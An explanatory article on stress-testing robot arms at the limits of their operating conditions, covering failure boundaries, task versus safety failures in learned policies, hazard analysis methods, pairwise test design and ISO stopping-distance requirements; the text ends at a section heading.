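# Stress-testing robots at the limits of their operating conditions

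## What a boundary case is, and what it means for a robot to fail unsafely

Stress-testing a robot means running it, before release, under increasingly difficult conditions, beyond those of ordinary use, until its behaviour becomes unreliable or dangerous. The practice has roots in software testing and in mechanical engineering, where a machine loads a part until it breaks. Much recent work concerns robot arms controlled by a trained neural network. Nobody can tell from the design of such an arm which conditions will make it fail, so engineers have to find them by testing.

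Take an arm that picks containers off a table and sets them on a tray while people work beside it. Four things vary from one pick to the next: the mass of the container, the friction between its surface and the gripper's fingers, the height of the table and the level of light. A condition that testers can vary in this way is a *factor*. The engineers designed and trained the arm on dry half-kilogram tubs, on a table 75 cm high, in office light of about 500 lux. Those are its *nominal conditions*. The maker promises customers rather more: containers from 50 g to 2 kg, dry or damp, tables from 70 to 80 cm, light from 200 to 1,000 lux. Together these declared ranges form the *operating envelope*. (The figures are invented, though of a plausible size.)

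A *boundary case* is a test at or near an operating limit, such as a 2 kg container with all other conditions normal. A *corner case* is a test with several factors near their limits at once, such as a damp 2 kg container on an 80 cm table in 200 lux light. Four factors with two limits each give 16 combinations of limits, and ten factors give 1,024.

The *failure boundary* is the set of conditions at which the failure rate crosses a stated level. Suppose testers repeat the pick many times at each mass, using damp containers, and the arm drops 1% of them at 1 kg, 50% at 1.5 kg and nearly all at 1.8 kg. If the stated level is 50%, the failure boundary passes through 1.5 kg. If it is 1%, the boundary passes through 1 kg, so a failure boundary means little without its level. With dry containers the 50% point might be 2.4 kg, because the arm can hold more weight when there is more friction. The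 boundary is therefore a curve when mass and friction both vary, and a surface with too many dimensions to draw when all four factors vary.

### Two meanings of "boundary"

The word now covers both a written limit, here 2 kg, and the point where the behaviour changes, here 1.5 kg for damp containers and 2.4 kg for dry ones. Engineers can calculate some limits of the second kind from motor and gripper data, but they have to find most by trial.

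In the example, the second boundary is 400 g above the first when the containers are dry, but below it when they are damp. A team that tested only dry containers at 2 kg would therefore pass the arm, and the customer would discover in wet weather that it fails more often than not in the top quarter of the promised range.

The worst value is not always the largest. A heavy container slips out of the fingers, but a very light one tips over or skids away when a finger brushes it, so the failure rate can be high at 50 g, low in the middle and high again at 2 kg. Lighting can also cause problems at both extremes, because too little hides the edge of the tub and too much throws glare off its lid. Real arms have also succeeded less often when experimenters changed the table height, even though it looks the most harmless of the four.

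### What software testers do at a limit

Software engineers have long tested programs at the limits of their inputs. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto, 2022) traces boundary value analysis, the usual name for this kind of testing, to an informal description by Myers in 1979, and a more formal relative, domain testing, to White and Cohen. A program handles whole groups of inputs the same way, and testing at the limits assumes that programmers are most likely to make mistakes where one group ends and the next begins.

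*Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) explains the method as a certifying body for software testers teaches it. Its example is a login name that must have 6 to 15 characters. In the simpler version of the method, the tester tries the lengths on either side of each limit, which are 5 and 6 at the lower limit and 15 and 16 at the upper, as well as an empty name (length 0). The stricter version also tests the neighbours on both sides of each of these values, which adds 4 and 7 at the lower limit. Hamburg and Roman list ten ways to write the lower-limit check with the wrong comparison sign. Testing lengths 5 and 6 exposes eight of them, and testing 4 and 7 exposes the other two.

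All this assumes that a programmer wrote a threshold into the code, such as a 5 or a 6, and the test checks whether the number and the comparison sign are right. A robot has a few thresholds of that kind. If its software must keep the speed below 0.8 m/s, it makes sense to test just below, at and just above that value. But the gripper has no programmed threshold at 2 kg. The arm will behave almost exactly the same at 2.01 kg as at 1.99 kg, so a tester who tries only those two masses learns almost nothing about where it starts to drop things.

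Hamburg and Roman describe a mild form of this problem in software. A bank charges 1% of each trade, rounded to the cent, with a minimum fee of one euro. The rule changes at 100 euros, but the fee is exactly one euro for trades of both 100.00 and 100.01, so testing those values cannot distinguish a correct program from a faulty one. They solve this by moving the test values outward to 99.49 and 100.50, where the 1% fee differs from the minimum. The equivalent for the arm would be to test at, say, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 kg.

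There is also a branch of the software work that starts from behaviour instead of the written limit. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) introduced it for programs whose specification is incomplete, inconsistent or missing. Dobslaw and colleagues automate the search with a simple ratio. For two inputs *a* and *b* to a program *P*, they divide the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs:

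d_out(P(a), P(b)) / d_in(a, b)

A high value means that two inputs are close together but produce very different results, so a boundary probably lies between them. This is much closer to what a robot tester needs, but the formula assigns one output to each input, and a robot can produce different results from the same input. The tester would first have to estimate the failure rate at each mass from repeated runs, and could then calculate how much that rate changes per 100 g.

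### Why robots are harder

Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, compared 247 papers on robot testing with the established theory of software testing. They found none that reported on boundary value analysis and none that explicitly dealt with load testing, in which testers raise the load until performance breaks down. Plenty of roboticists test at the limits under other names, and a survey that depends on labels can miss their work. Still, the finding suggests that few people have systematically applied boundary value analysis to robots, and Chur and colleagues describe several features of robots that help to explain why.

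The first is that a robot's surroundings vary continuously. The length of a login name is a whole number, but a mass of 1.5 kg has no natural next value. Hamburg and Roman sensibly advise testers to choose a level of precision and work with it, but they add that the syllabus method does not readily extend to inputs with several variables. The arm has four input variables, two of which interact.

Chance also affects the results, since sensor noise and small variations in the motors can make two trials with identical settings end differently. If the arm drops one container in ten at a given setting, a tester who runs ten trials will see no drops about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power).

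The remaining difficulty is physical harm. A failed test of the arm at 2.5 kg may strip a gearbox or drop the container on somebody's foot, whereas a failed software test produces a wrong answer on a screen. This risk makes people least willing to run the most informative trials.

Learned control makes the first two difficulties worse. A *policy* is the program that turns sensor readings into movements. Engineers used to write policies by hand, but now they often train a neural network on recordings of people guiding a robot through a task. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the tub on the tray") and outputs movements. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes VLAs as highly sensitive to an object's shape, position and appearance, to lighting, and to the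 phrasing of the instruction. Many of these policies also choose each movement at random from a range of plausible ones, so the same image can lead to different movements.

Agia also warns that shifts too small for a person to notice may take a policy outside the conditions its training covered well, and that the policy may then fail abruptly. This undermines an explicit assumption of boundary value analysis, that if two values belong to the same group, every value between them does too. A policy that succeeds at 300 lux and at 700 lux may fail at 500 because of one badly placed shadow. Testing the ends of a range is still worthwhile, but with a learned policy it gives no assurance about the values in between.

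Testers usually avoid the danger and cost of physical trials by using a *simulator*, a program that computes how a virtual robot, its sensors and the objects around it would move. They can repeat a scene thousands of times without breaking anything. In Afzal's (2020) survey of robot developers, *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing*, 85% of participants used simulation for testing, but they also complained that it differed from reality and that they could not reproduce some runs. Chur and colleagues point out that friction, bending materials and sensor noise are among the hardest things to simulate. This is a problem for the example, since friction is one of its four factors. The difference between a robot's behavior in simulation and in the physical world is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

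### Failing the task and failing unsafely

So far "failure" has mostly meant a dropped container, which doesn't separate whether the arm did its job from whether it did anything that could hurt someone. A *success rate* is the share of trials in which the robot completes its task, so it measures only the first. A *safety failure* is an outcome that can cause harm, such as a collision, excessive force, a dropped load or a fall, whether or not the robot completed the task. Robots complete tasks both with and without safety failures, and they also fail tasks both with and without them.

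| | No safety failure | Safety failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Task completed** | The container reaches the tray and the arm touches nothing else. | The container reaches the tray, but on the way the robot struck a worker's forearm. |
| **Task not completed** | The gripper closes on air beside the container and the arm returns to its starting place. | The container slips out in mid-air and lands on a worker's foot. |

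A test that records only success would count the struck forearm as a good result and the harmless missed grasp as a bad one. Recording only safety can also mislead. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) defines a safety violation rate, the share of runs with at least one action that breaks a preset safety rule, and notes that a model could score well on safety by refusing every task. Tests therefore need to report both task success and safety violations.

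In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 66 simulated tabletop scenes with hazards such as hot pans, fragile objects nearby and narrow gaps, and sorted every run of four policies into the four cells. In the table below, OpenVLA-oft is a VLA and ACT is a smaller policy that learned by copying demonstrations.

| Policy | Completed, safe | Completed, unsafe | Not completed, safe | Not completed, unsafe |
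|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

ACT, a weak policy, broke a safety rule in 54% of its failures, compared with 29% for OpenVLA-oft. It also broke a safety rule in 37.5% of its successes, compared with 12.5% for OpenVLA-oft. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable policies are generally safer.

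That reading looks too hopeful given the results of a larger study. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety scoring to the recorded runs of 24 policies on two existing, unmodified simulated test suites. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks on average, yet each broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. In the simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke one. Among five kitchen policies compared directly, success ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe runs stayed between 49% and 52%. Success and safety rose together across all the suites, but mostly because some suites are harder in both respects; within a single suite the link was weak. On this evidence, a high success rate is a poor measure of safety, although failed runs broke a rule more often than successful ones (58% against 22%).

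How alarming these numbers are depends on what counts as unsafe. Fan and colleagues limited contact force to 200 newtons, a figure they took from a technical specification for robots that work beside people. But their rules also forbid pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 mm or tilting a carried one more than 15 degrees, so a run can count as unsafe for harmlessly shifting a salt shaker by 6 mm. The simulated scenes contained no people, so the results concern proxies for harm. In one kitchen task every successful run of every policy broke a rule, which may reflect a fault in the rule or the task. In a small trial on a physical arm, the team checked video for only two kinds of violation and still found 4 unsafe runs among 26 successes. The highest figures come from *RedVLA* (2026), where 36% to 64% of all runs, depending on the model, both completed the task and broke the safety rule.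 The researchers had arranged those scenes to provoke violations, so the figures show that the combination is easy to produce, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

Sometimes a test's rules hide the harm. In simulated navigation, a robot that hits an obstacle commonly slides along it and can still succeed. Pham (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, added a guard against collisions to five navigation programs. When robots could slide, the guard did not change their success rates, but the share of collision-free successes rose by 4 to 12 percentage points. When Pham made obstacles stop the robot, the same guard raised success rates by 7 to 29 percentage points.

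One factor can therefore have two failure boundaries, one for the task and one for safety, at different levels. Lyu and colleagues saw a hint of this when they degraded the camera images step by step. The robots intruded further into hazardous margins, and for longer, before safe success had fully collapsed. If the example arm behaves the same way as the light fades, it will begin to pass too close to people's hands while it still delivers most of its containers.

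## Choosing which conditions to push and how far

Engineers can calculate part of a failure boundary before the arm moves, and use the result to decide where physical trials are worth running. Some factors have no formula, so engineers have to reason about what might go wrong. They then have a list of factors with a few values for each, and must decide which values to test together.

### Grip and torque

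A two-finger gripper holds a container by squeezing it. Each finger presses with a force F, and friction lets that finger carry a load of up to μF, where the friction coefficient μ describes how well the two surfaces hold each other. During a lift the fingers have to support the container's weight and also accelerate it upward. The grip therefore holds as long as

2 × μ × F ≥ m × (g + a)

where m is the mass, g is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and a is the upward acceleration.

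Suppose the example gripper squeezes with 40 N and the arm accelerates upward at 2 m/s². With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the fingers can carry 32 N, which corresponds to about 2.7 kg. With a coefficient of 0.2, the limit drops to 1.35 kg. The limit is therefore a curve of maximum mass against friction, which a single "maximum payload" on a data sheet doesn't show. The drop rates invented earlier for the arm fit this curve reasonably well. Their 50% points, 2.4 kg for dry containers and 1.5 kg for damp ones, correspond to coefficients of about 0.35 and 0.22. Carrying the promised 2 kg requires a coefficient of about 0.3.

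A team that has calculated the limit can concentrate its trials around it instead of spreading the test masses evenly from 50 g to 2 kg. If the coefficient for damp containers is 0.2, give or take 20%, the calculated limit is between 1.1 and 1.6 kg. Most of the damp trials belong in that range, with a couple well outside it in case the calculation is badly wrong. Search algorithms can later fit the curve to the results, but the team has to give them a starting point.

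The formula also includes acceleration and grip force, which were not among the original four factors. If the arm accelerates at 5 m/s² instead of 2, the limit for a coefficient of 0.4 falls from 2.7 to about 2.2 kg. Somebody may turn the grip force down because 40 N dents a thin tub. The team has to check whether the software holds both quantities constant, and add any that vary to the list of factors. The formula can also overestimate the limit, because it assumes that the fingers press squarely on either side of the centre of mass. A tub gripped off-centre tends to rotate, and resisting the rotation uses up some of the friction.

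The motors impose a separate limit. A load's torque at the shoulder joint is its weight times its horizontal distance from the joint (m × g × reach), so 3 kg needs about 25 N m at a reach of 0.85 m and about 12 N m at 0.4 m. If the shoulder motor has 25 N m to spare after holding up the arm itself, it can hold 3 kg at 0.85 m but only 2.3 kg at 1.1 m. A larger table therefore lowers the safe weight if the arm has to reach farther across it, which is easy to overlook. Accelerating the load upward at 2 m/s² raises the required torque by another 20%, which lowers the limit at 0.85 m to about 2.5 kg.

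At that reach, a tub with a friction coefficient of 0.4 overloads the motor shortly before it slips, while one with a coefficient of 0.2 slips long before the motor overloads. An overloaded motor may only cause a task failure, with the controller stopping the arm while the tub is still in its fingers, but a tub that slips falls on whatever is underneath.

### Why light is harder

A camera measures light with some random error, and in dim conditions the error makes up more of the image. For a sensor limited only by the randomness of light, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the square root of the light level, so going from 500 to 200 lux lowers it by a factor of about 1.6. The camera can compensate with a longer exposure, but this blurs anything that moves. Brighter light causes glare, and a strong lamp on one side casts a shadow with an edge as sharp as the tub's.

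An engineer can calculate how noisy a camera's image will be at a given light level, but not whether a neural network will still put the gripper in the right place. Lux is also a poor guide to what the camera will see, because a window on an overcast day and a spotlight can both deliver 500 lux to the table and produce very different images. For testing purposes, light is several factors, including level, direction, color and flicker, and varying only the level leaves the others untested.

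### Guide words

Engineers can still guess methodically where there is no formula. The best-known method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which began in the chemical industry and now has an international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). A team combines each quantity in the system with a short list of guide words, such as "more", "less", "none" and "other than". For the flow in a pipe, "more" means the flow is too high and "none" means a blockage. The team then records the consequences of every combination that makes sense. This is tedious, but it makes people consider cases they would otherwise skip.

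Applied to the example arm, the method might produce this:

| Factor | More | Less | None | Other than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mass** | An overfilled tub slips or overloads the shoulder motor. | An empty tub skids away when a finger brushes it. | Nobody has put a tub there, and the fingers close on air or on a hand. | Liquid sloshes, so the load shifts during the lift. |
| **Friction** | A sticky label holds the tub to one finger after release. | A damp tub slips in mid-air. | Oil on the tub lets the fingers slide up without lifting it. | One side is wet and the other dry, so the tub twists. |
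| **Table height** | The gripper hits the lid or the table on its way down. | The fingers close above the rim. | Someone has moved the table, and the arm reaches into the space where people walk. | The table slopes or wobbles. |
| **Light** | Glare hides the rim. | The image is noisy or blurred. | The image contains only sensor noise, but the policy still outputs movements. | A person's shadow moves across the tub. |

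Several of these cells describe safety failures that a grid of masses and heights would not include, such as a hand where the tub should be. Others add a factor to the tests. For example, including "sloshing" means that someone has to decide how full the test containers should be.

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues did this for computer vision in general. They divided the path that information takes from the scene to the program into five locations: light sources, the medium the light crosses, objects, the observer (the camera) and the algorithm. They then applied guide words to the parameters of each location, which produced a public checklist with more than 900 entries. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023) extended the method to sensors that measure distance with a laser.

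The first rows of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* concern the number of light sources. With no light source, heat and stray current in the sensor can still produce a false input. "More" light sources than expected can cause overexposure, which is obvious, or a lack of shadows, which can confuse an algorithm that relies on them. A tester who regards an evenly lit room as the easy case would probably not have tried it without the checklist.

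A guide word gives a direction but no amount, so "more mass" could mean 2.1 kg or 5 kg. The grip formula determines how far to push mass and friction, and safety standards prescribe some other values. For light, it makes sense to take meter readings around the customer's building on a sunny afternoon and a winter morning, then test somewhat beyond the highest and lowest.

### Starting from the surroundings

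Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, found a weakness in guide words when they tried them on the design of a robot waiter. Over six sessions in 2011, they went through tasks such as picking up a cup, using guide words devised for software: omission, commission, early, late, coarse (an obviously wrong value) and subtle (a wrong but plausible value).

The team noted that if the grip was too weak, the cup might slip at once and spill its contents on the bar, or slip later and spill them on the floor. A tester who ends each trial as soon as the container leaves the table would miss the late slip, so the length of time the gripper holds the load should be one of the factors tested.

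But the team kept drifting away from the guide words during the sessions. The guide words applied to the robot's own functions, whereas the harm depended on what was around it. A robot that crosses a room too fast may knock over a chair or hit a child, and none of the guide words led the team to think of the child. Dogramadzi and colleagues worried that manufacturers might mistake such lists for a full assessment because they look so complete.

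Their alternative, environmental survey hazard analysis, begins with everything the robot could meet, whether or not it relates to the robot's job. The analyst goes through the fixed surroundings, including ambient conditions such as light and temperature; then objects that do not move purposefully, sorted by shape; and finally agents (people, animals and other machines). For a robot that guides residents around a care home, the list included full-length mirrors, beads spilt on the floor, fire sprinklers, salt in the air near the coast, temperatures from about 5 °C to above 40 °C, and children who play with the robot.

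For the arm, such a survey might find that some containers come from a cold store next door. Condensation forms on them, so room temperature and humidity affect friction, though the grip formula includes neither.

The evidence for the method is thin. In the first trial, four people used it for less than two hours, with help from its inventors. One student drew up the care-home list by brainstorming, without visiting a care home. A group that tried it on a search-and-rescue robot struggled because nobody involved knew enough about rescue work. Caleb-Solly and Harper have continued to develop the method in *Towards an ontological framework for environmental survey hazard analysis of autonomous systems*. Its main practical requirement, that someone who knows the place take part, seems right for any of these methods.

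### Triggering conditions and situation coverage

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, calls the entries that such analyses produce *triggering conditions*. The standard deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a scene that sets off a hazardous reaction because the system's specification or performance falls short. Low sun that blinds a camera is a typical example. The standard does not apply to robot arms, but it usefully separates the condition from the weakness it exposes. Dim light does no harm to the example arm by itself. It becomes a triggering condition if it makes the policy mistake a worker's pale sleeve for a tub. A team that records both the condition and the weakness knows to include a pale sleeve as well as dim light in the test scene.

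Testers who have listed the conditions still need a way to decide when to stop. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed measuring the share of possible situations tested, much as software engineers measure the share of a program's code that their tests have run. In their example, a simulated car may meet four types of road user: another car, a bicycle, a lorry or a pedestrian. Roads can leave a junction only to the north, south, east and west, which allows 15 junction shapes. Testing each junction shape and each road user at least once means covering 19 items. Testing every road user at every junction shape means covering 60 combinations, and Alexander and colleagues think this larger set is much more likely to be useful.

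They also distinguish coverage that testers assess before a run from coverage they measure during it. Before a run, testers can confirm only that the map contains a T-junction and a lorry. During the run, they can check whether the car met the lorry at the junction, and tick the box only if it did. For the arm, a team might define 12 boxes from four stages of the pick and three positions of a dummy hand, and count a box only if the hand was there while the arm passed.

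Testers who treat a box as covered assume that the robot would behave the same way in every situation that belongs in it, which Alexander and colleagues call the uniformity hypothesis. Agia's warning about abrupt failures gives good reason to doubt this assumption for learned policies. Alexander and colleagues admit that a team could fill all 60 boxes without triggering faults that depend on the speed or direction of approach. They suggest filling each box perhaps ten times with varied runs and never relying on the coverage measure alone.

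*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* compared situation coverage with random test generation on a simple simulated vehicle containing planted faults, and found that situation coverage performed only very slightly better. Its main benefit may come earlier, when people have to list the kinds of situation the tests should cover. *SASSI* (Lesage and Alexander, 2021) proposed using situation coverage in simulation for robots that work beside people. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) combined varied test cases with live monitoring for safety violations to assess a drone in a mine.

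### Nine runs instead of 81

Even a short list of conditions produces too many combinations to test. Four factors at three levels each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 cases. If results vary by chance, so that each case must be repeated ten times, that makes 810 trials.

*Pairwise testing* reduces the number by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Four factors form six pairs of factors, each with nine pairs of values, which makes 54 pairs of values in all. A single run covers six of them at once, so nine runs are enough if no pair ever repeats. This set achieves that:

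| Run | Mass | Friction coefficient | Table height | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 g | 0.2 | 70 cm | 200 lux |
| 2 | 50 g | 0.3 | 75 cm | 500 lux |
| 3 | 50 g | 0.4 | 80 cm | 1,000 lux |
| 4 | 500 g | 0.2 | 75 cm | 1,000 lux |
| 5 | 500 g | 0.3 | 80 cm | 200 lux |
| 6 | 500 g | 0.4 | 70 cm | 500 lux |
| 7 | 2 kg | 0.2 | 80 cm | 500 lux |
| 8 | 2 kg | 0.3 | 70 cm | 1,000 lux |
| 9 | 2 kg | 0.4 | 75 cm | 200 lux |

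Any two values from different columns appear together in exactly one run. The grip formula predicts that the tub will slip in run 7, where the limit is 1.35 kg, and that run 8 will be borderline, with a limit of 2.03 kg.

Using fewer runs makes failures harder to trace. If only run 7 fails, any of its six pairs of values could be responsible. None of those pairs occurs in another run, so the team needs further runs to identify mass and friction as the cause. The set also leaves 14 of the 16 corners untested, because only runs 1 and 3 have all four factors at a limit. The untested corners include the damp 2 kg container on an 80 cm table in 200 lux, which a worried engineer would probably try first.

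### Does the evidence from software carry over?

The argument for testing conditions in pairs is that few failures need more than two conditions to coincide. The evidence comes mainly from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each recorded failure. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had good enough records for this count. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of those 109 flaws, and the most complicated needed four conditions. For a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions accounted for more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. In 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, one condition was enough for 67% of the failures, two or fewer for 93%,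 and three or fewer for 98%.

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a device failure similar to one a robot might have. The device failed when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute, though either setting alone was harmless.

Testing pairs of factors is not always enough, however. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reported that pairwise testing could find from 50% to 97% of software faults, depending on the study. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* now advises covering all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, but adds that even this does not guarantee finding every defect. An older NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, describes the data as "certainly not conclusive".

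Of the programs that Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reviewed, the planning software that ran NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human intervention is the closest to a robot. Testing all pairs of inputs found more than 80% of the flaws in two classes of planning error, but only about half of those in the planning engine and its interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues also limit their argument to inputs with a small set of separate values, and to software whose behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events. A robot arm meets neither condition, because its factors vary continuously and each movement depends on where the last one left the tub.

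One recommendation for continuous inputs is to divide each range into groups and test one value from each. We can use the grip formula to check how well this works. Suppose a robot lifts a 1.6 kg container with a friction coefficient of 0.30, a grip of 40 N and an upward acceleration of 2 m/s². The fingers can carry 24 N and need to carry 18.9 N. The container might also be slightly damp (0.27), the grip might weaken to 36 N, or the acceleration might rise to 3.5 m/s². The fingers can still hold the container after any one of these changes, but with all three they can carry only 19.4 N and need to carry 21.3 N, so the container slips.

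| What changes | Fingers can carry | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and grip | 19.4 N | 18.9 N | holds |
| Friction and acceleration | 21.6 N | 21.3 N | holds |
| Grip and acceleration | 21.6 N | 21.3 N | holds |
| All three | 19.4 N | 21.3 N | slips |

The robot holds the tub under any two of the changes but drops it under all three, so a pairwise test at these values would miss the failure. If the tester had lowered the friction coefficient to 0.2 instead of 0.27, the fingers could have carried only 16 N, and the reduced friction alone would have caused the slip.

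NIST's counts of how many conditions combine to cause a software failure do not apply directly to robots. The code usually determines that number in software, but in a physical system small losses of margin add up, so the number depends on how far the tester pushes each factor. A possible remedy is to choose test values well beyond the expected range, because larger steps can turn a failure that needs three factors into one that needs two, or one. Testers would still have to check afterwards that the failure matters at realistic values.

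When a physical factor makes failure more likely in only one direction, testers can also try just its worst value, a shortcut that software rarely allows. A tub is always more likely to slip if it is heavier, has less friction, is gripped more weakly or is lifted faster. Apart from chance, an arm that holds the tub at the worst values of all four will hold it everywhere else in the envelope, so one corner can replace the whole grid. The shortcut fails for any factor that causes trouble at both extremes, such as lighting, or mass when a light tub can skid away. Pairwise or higher combinations make most sense for those factors, and for learned policies generally, since nobody knows in advance which direction is worse.

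The time available for testing then limits how many factors to combine. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that 20 inputs with ten values each would need about 20,000 tests to cover every combination of values for any four inputs. A computer can run that many software tests overnight, but a robot that takes five minutes per trial would need more than two months of continuous work. For ten factors at three levels, the same rule of thumb gives roughly 160 to 240 runs before any repeats, which is feasible for a team that can spare a robot for a month or two.

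### Factors nobody listed

All these methods work from a list of conditions that people wrote. A grid can cover every combination of mass, friction, height and light and still miss that a worker's radio interferes with the gripper, if nobody listed radios as a condition.

Some omissions happen because the study's scope is too narrow. In the rescue-robot study by Dogramadzi and colleagues, the designers first assumed that a rescuer handing rubble to the robot would know what size its gripper could hold, so they treated rubble size as under control. Then somebody pointed out that a tired rescuer might pick up the wrong piece. University of York's *Identifying hazards* reports that studying the technology and its main task gives a very different picture from studying the whole workplace, and that the experience of the person leading the exercise significantly affects the outcome. Intertek (2026),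 a company that sells robot testing and so has an interest in the matter, lists environmental and application-specific hazards among those that risk assessments commonly overlook.

Other factors go unnoticed because the laboratory never changes them. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, examined bugs that are hard to reproduce. These tend to involve more factors, some of them indirect, and combination testing can find them only if the indirect factors are present during the test. For the arm, an indirect factor might be a gripper pad that has worn smooth over 50,000 picks. If every test uses a new pad, varying the masses will not show how the arm performs with a worn one.

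A team can vary factors it doesn't know about by spreading the trials over several weeks, using different robots and operators, borrowing containers that have been through the customer's dishwasher, and running some of the trials in the customer's building. If the drop rate at 1 kg is 1% one week and 6% the next with the same settings, something that affects the grip is missing from the team's list of factors.

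## Bench tests at the worst conditions that safety standards prescribe

For some hazards, a safety standard sets the test conditions. A tester puts the robot under the prescribed load, speed or light level and measures one physical quantity, such as how far the arm travels after someone presses the stop button.

The main standard for industrial arms is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot as it leaves the factory, which ISO treats as an incomplete machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the workpieces and the program. Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot", because the danger depends on the whole application, including the load, which in ISO's examples may be a small hot metal bolt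 or a large box of paper tissues. The example arm therefore needs testing at the maker's site and again at the customer's, with the real tubs and table.

### How far an arm travels after a stop

Part 1 has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance, and makers publish the results. ABB's *Product specification* (2025) for the IRB 6760, a factory arm that carries up to 200 kg, includes such results and distinguishes two kinds of stop. In a category 0 stop, the controller cuts the power at once and the brakes halt the arm. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm under control before the power goes off.

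ABB stops the three largest joints one at a time, at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum load and reach. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* follows the 2011 edition of the standard. It varies speed in the same three steps for category 1 stops, but measures category 0 stops only at maximum speed, reach and load.

In a category 0 stop, the base joint of ABB's arm turns another 47.8° and takes 0.74 s to come to rest. With the arm at its full reach of about 3.2 m, the wrist would travel about 2.6 m in that time. If the joint starts at its top speed of 110° per second and brakes evenly, the braking must begin after a delay of about 0.13 s.

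That delay is one reason for testing lighter loads as well. An arm that is accelerating when the stop signal arrives keeps accelerating during the delay, and a lightly loaded arm gains more speed. ABB warns that its graphs can therefore show a longer stopping distance for a small load than for a large one.

The published data also do not cover a light load held far from the mounting plate, such as a long, nearly empty tray. The centre of mass was 30 cm from the plate for the 200 kg test load, 20 cm for the 133 kg load and 10 cm for the 67 kg load.

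ABB obtained some of the figures by simulation and tells buyers to validate the braking distance for each application. Moving several joints at once can lengthen or shorten the stop, and individual brakes differ. For this test, the buyer fits the real tool and load, runs the arm at full speed, presses the emergency stop while a computer logs the joint's position, and repeats this for every stop button. ABB warns that emergency stops at high speed or with heavy loads shorten the life of the gearboxes, which discourages people from running hundreds of such stops.

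All these figures hold only if the stopping system works. Epson's *Appendix C*, from a manual for a smaller robot, tells customers who want to allow for a single failure to add 500 ms to the stopping time and to assume that each joint keeps moving until it hits its mechanical stop.

### From stopping distance to distance from people

If a constant force F brakes a mass m that is moving at speed v, the stopping distance and time are

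d = m × v² / (2 × F) and t = m × v / F

A braking force of 100 N stops a 10 kg mass moving at 1 m/s in 5 cm and 0.10 s, and a 15 kg mass at the same speed in 7.5 cm and 0.15 s. Doubling the speed would quadruple the stopping distance, so an error in the speed setting affects the distance more than the same percentage error in the load.

An extra 2.5 cm sounds harmless, but the person keeps walking while the arm slows down. ISO 13855 is the standard for how far a light curtain or scanner must be from the danger it guards. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, by a maker of such equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

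S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is the person's approach speed, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand. T is the response time of the whole system, including the time the robot takes to stop. D_DS allows for how far somebody can reach before the device detects them, and Z allows for features of the particular installation. The heavier load adds 0.05 s to T, so the scanner must be 8 cm farther back for a walking person and 10 cm for a reaching hand.

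This formula gives the distance to a fixed danger zone. If the arm can move towards the person, the distance must also include the arm's own travel. A mandatory annex in Part 2 covers the distance for this case, which is called speed and separation monitoring. The table below shows the main terms for a person who walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, assuming the system takes 0.1 s to react before it brakes.

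| Moving mass | Person walks | Arm moves before braking | Arm moves while braking | Distance needed, before allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 32 cm | 10 cm | 5 cm | 47 cm |
| 15 kg | 40 cm | 10 cm | 7.5 cm | 57.5 cm |

The extra 5 kg raises the required distance by 10.5 cm, about four times the increase in the braking distance. An installer who measured the stop with an empty tub would set the protective distance too short for a full one.

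The walking speed is an assumption about the worst case. DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's accident insurers, uses the same 1,600 mm/s for zones that a three-dimensional sensor monitors. That is a brisk walking pace, and somebody who runs or stumbles towards the arm will exceed it.

### Pressing and striking a person

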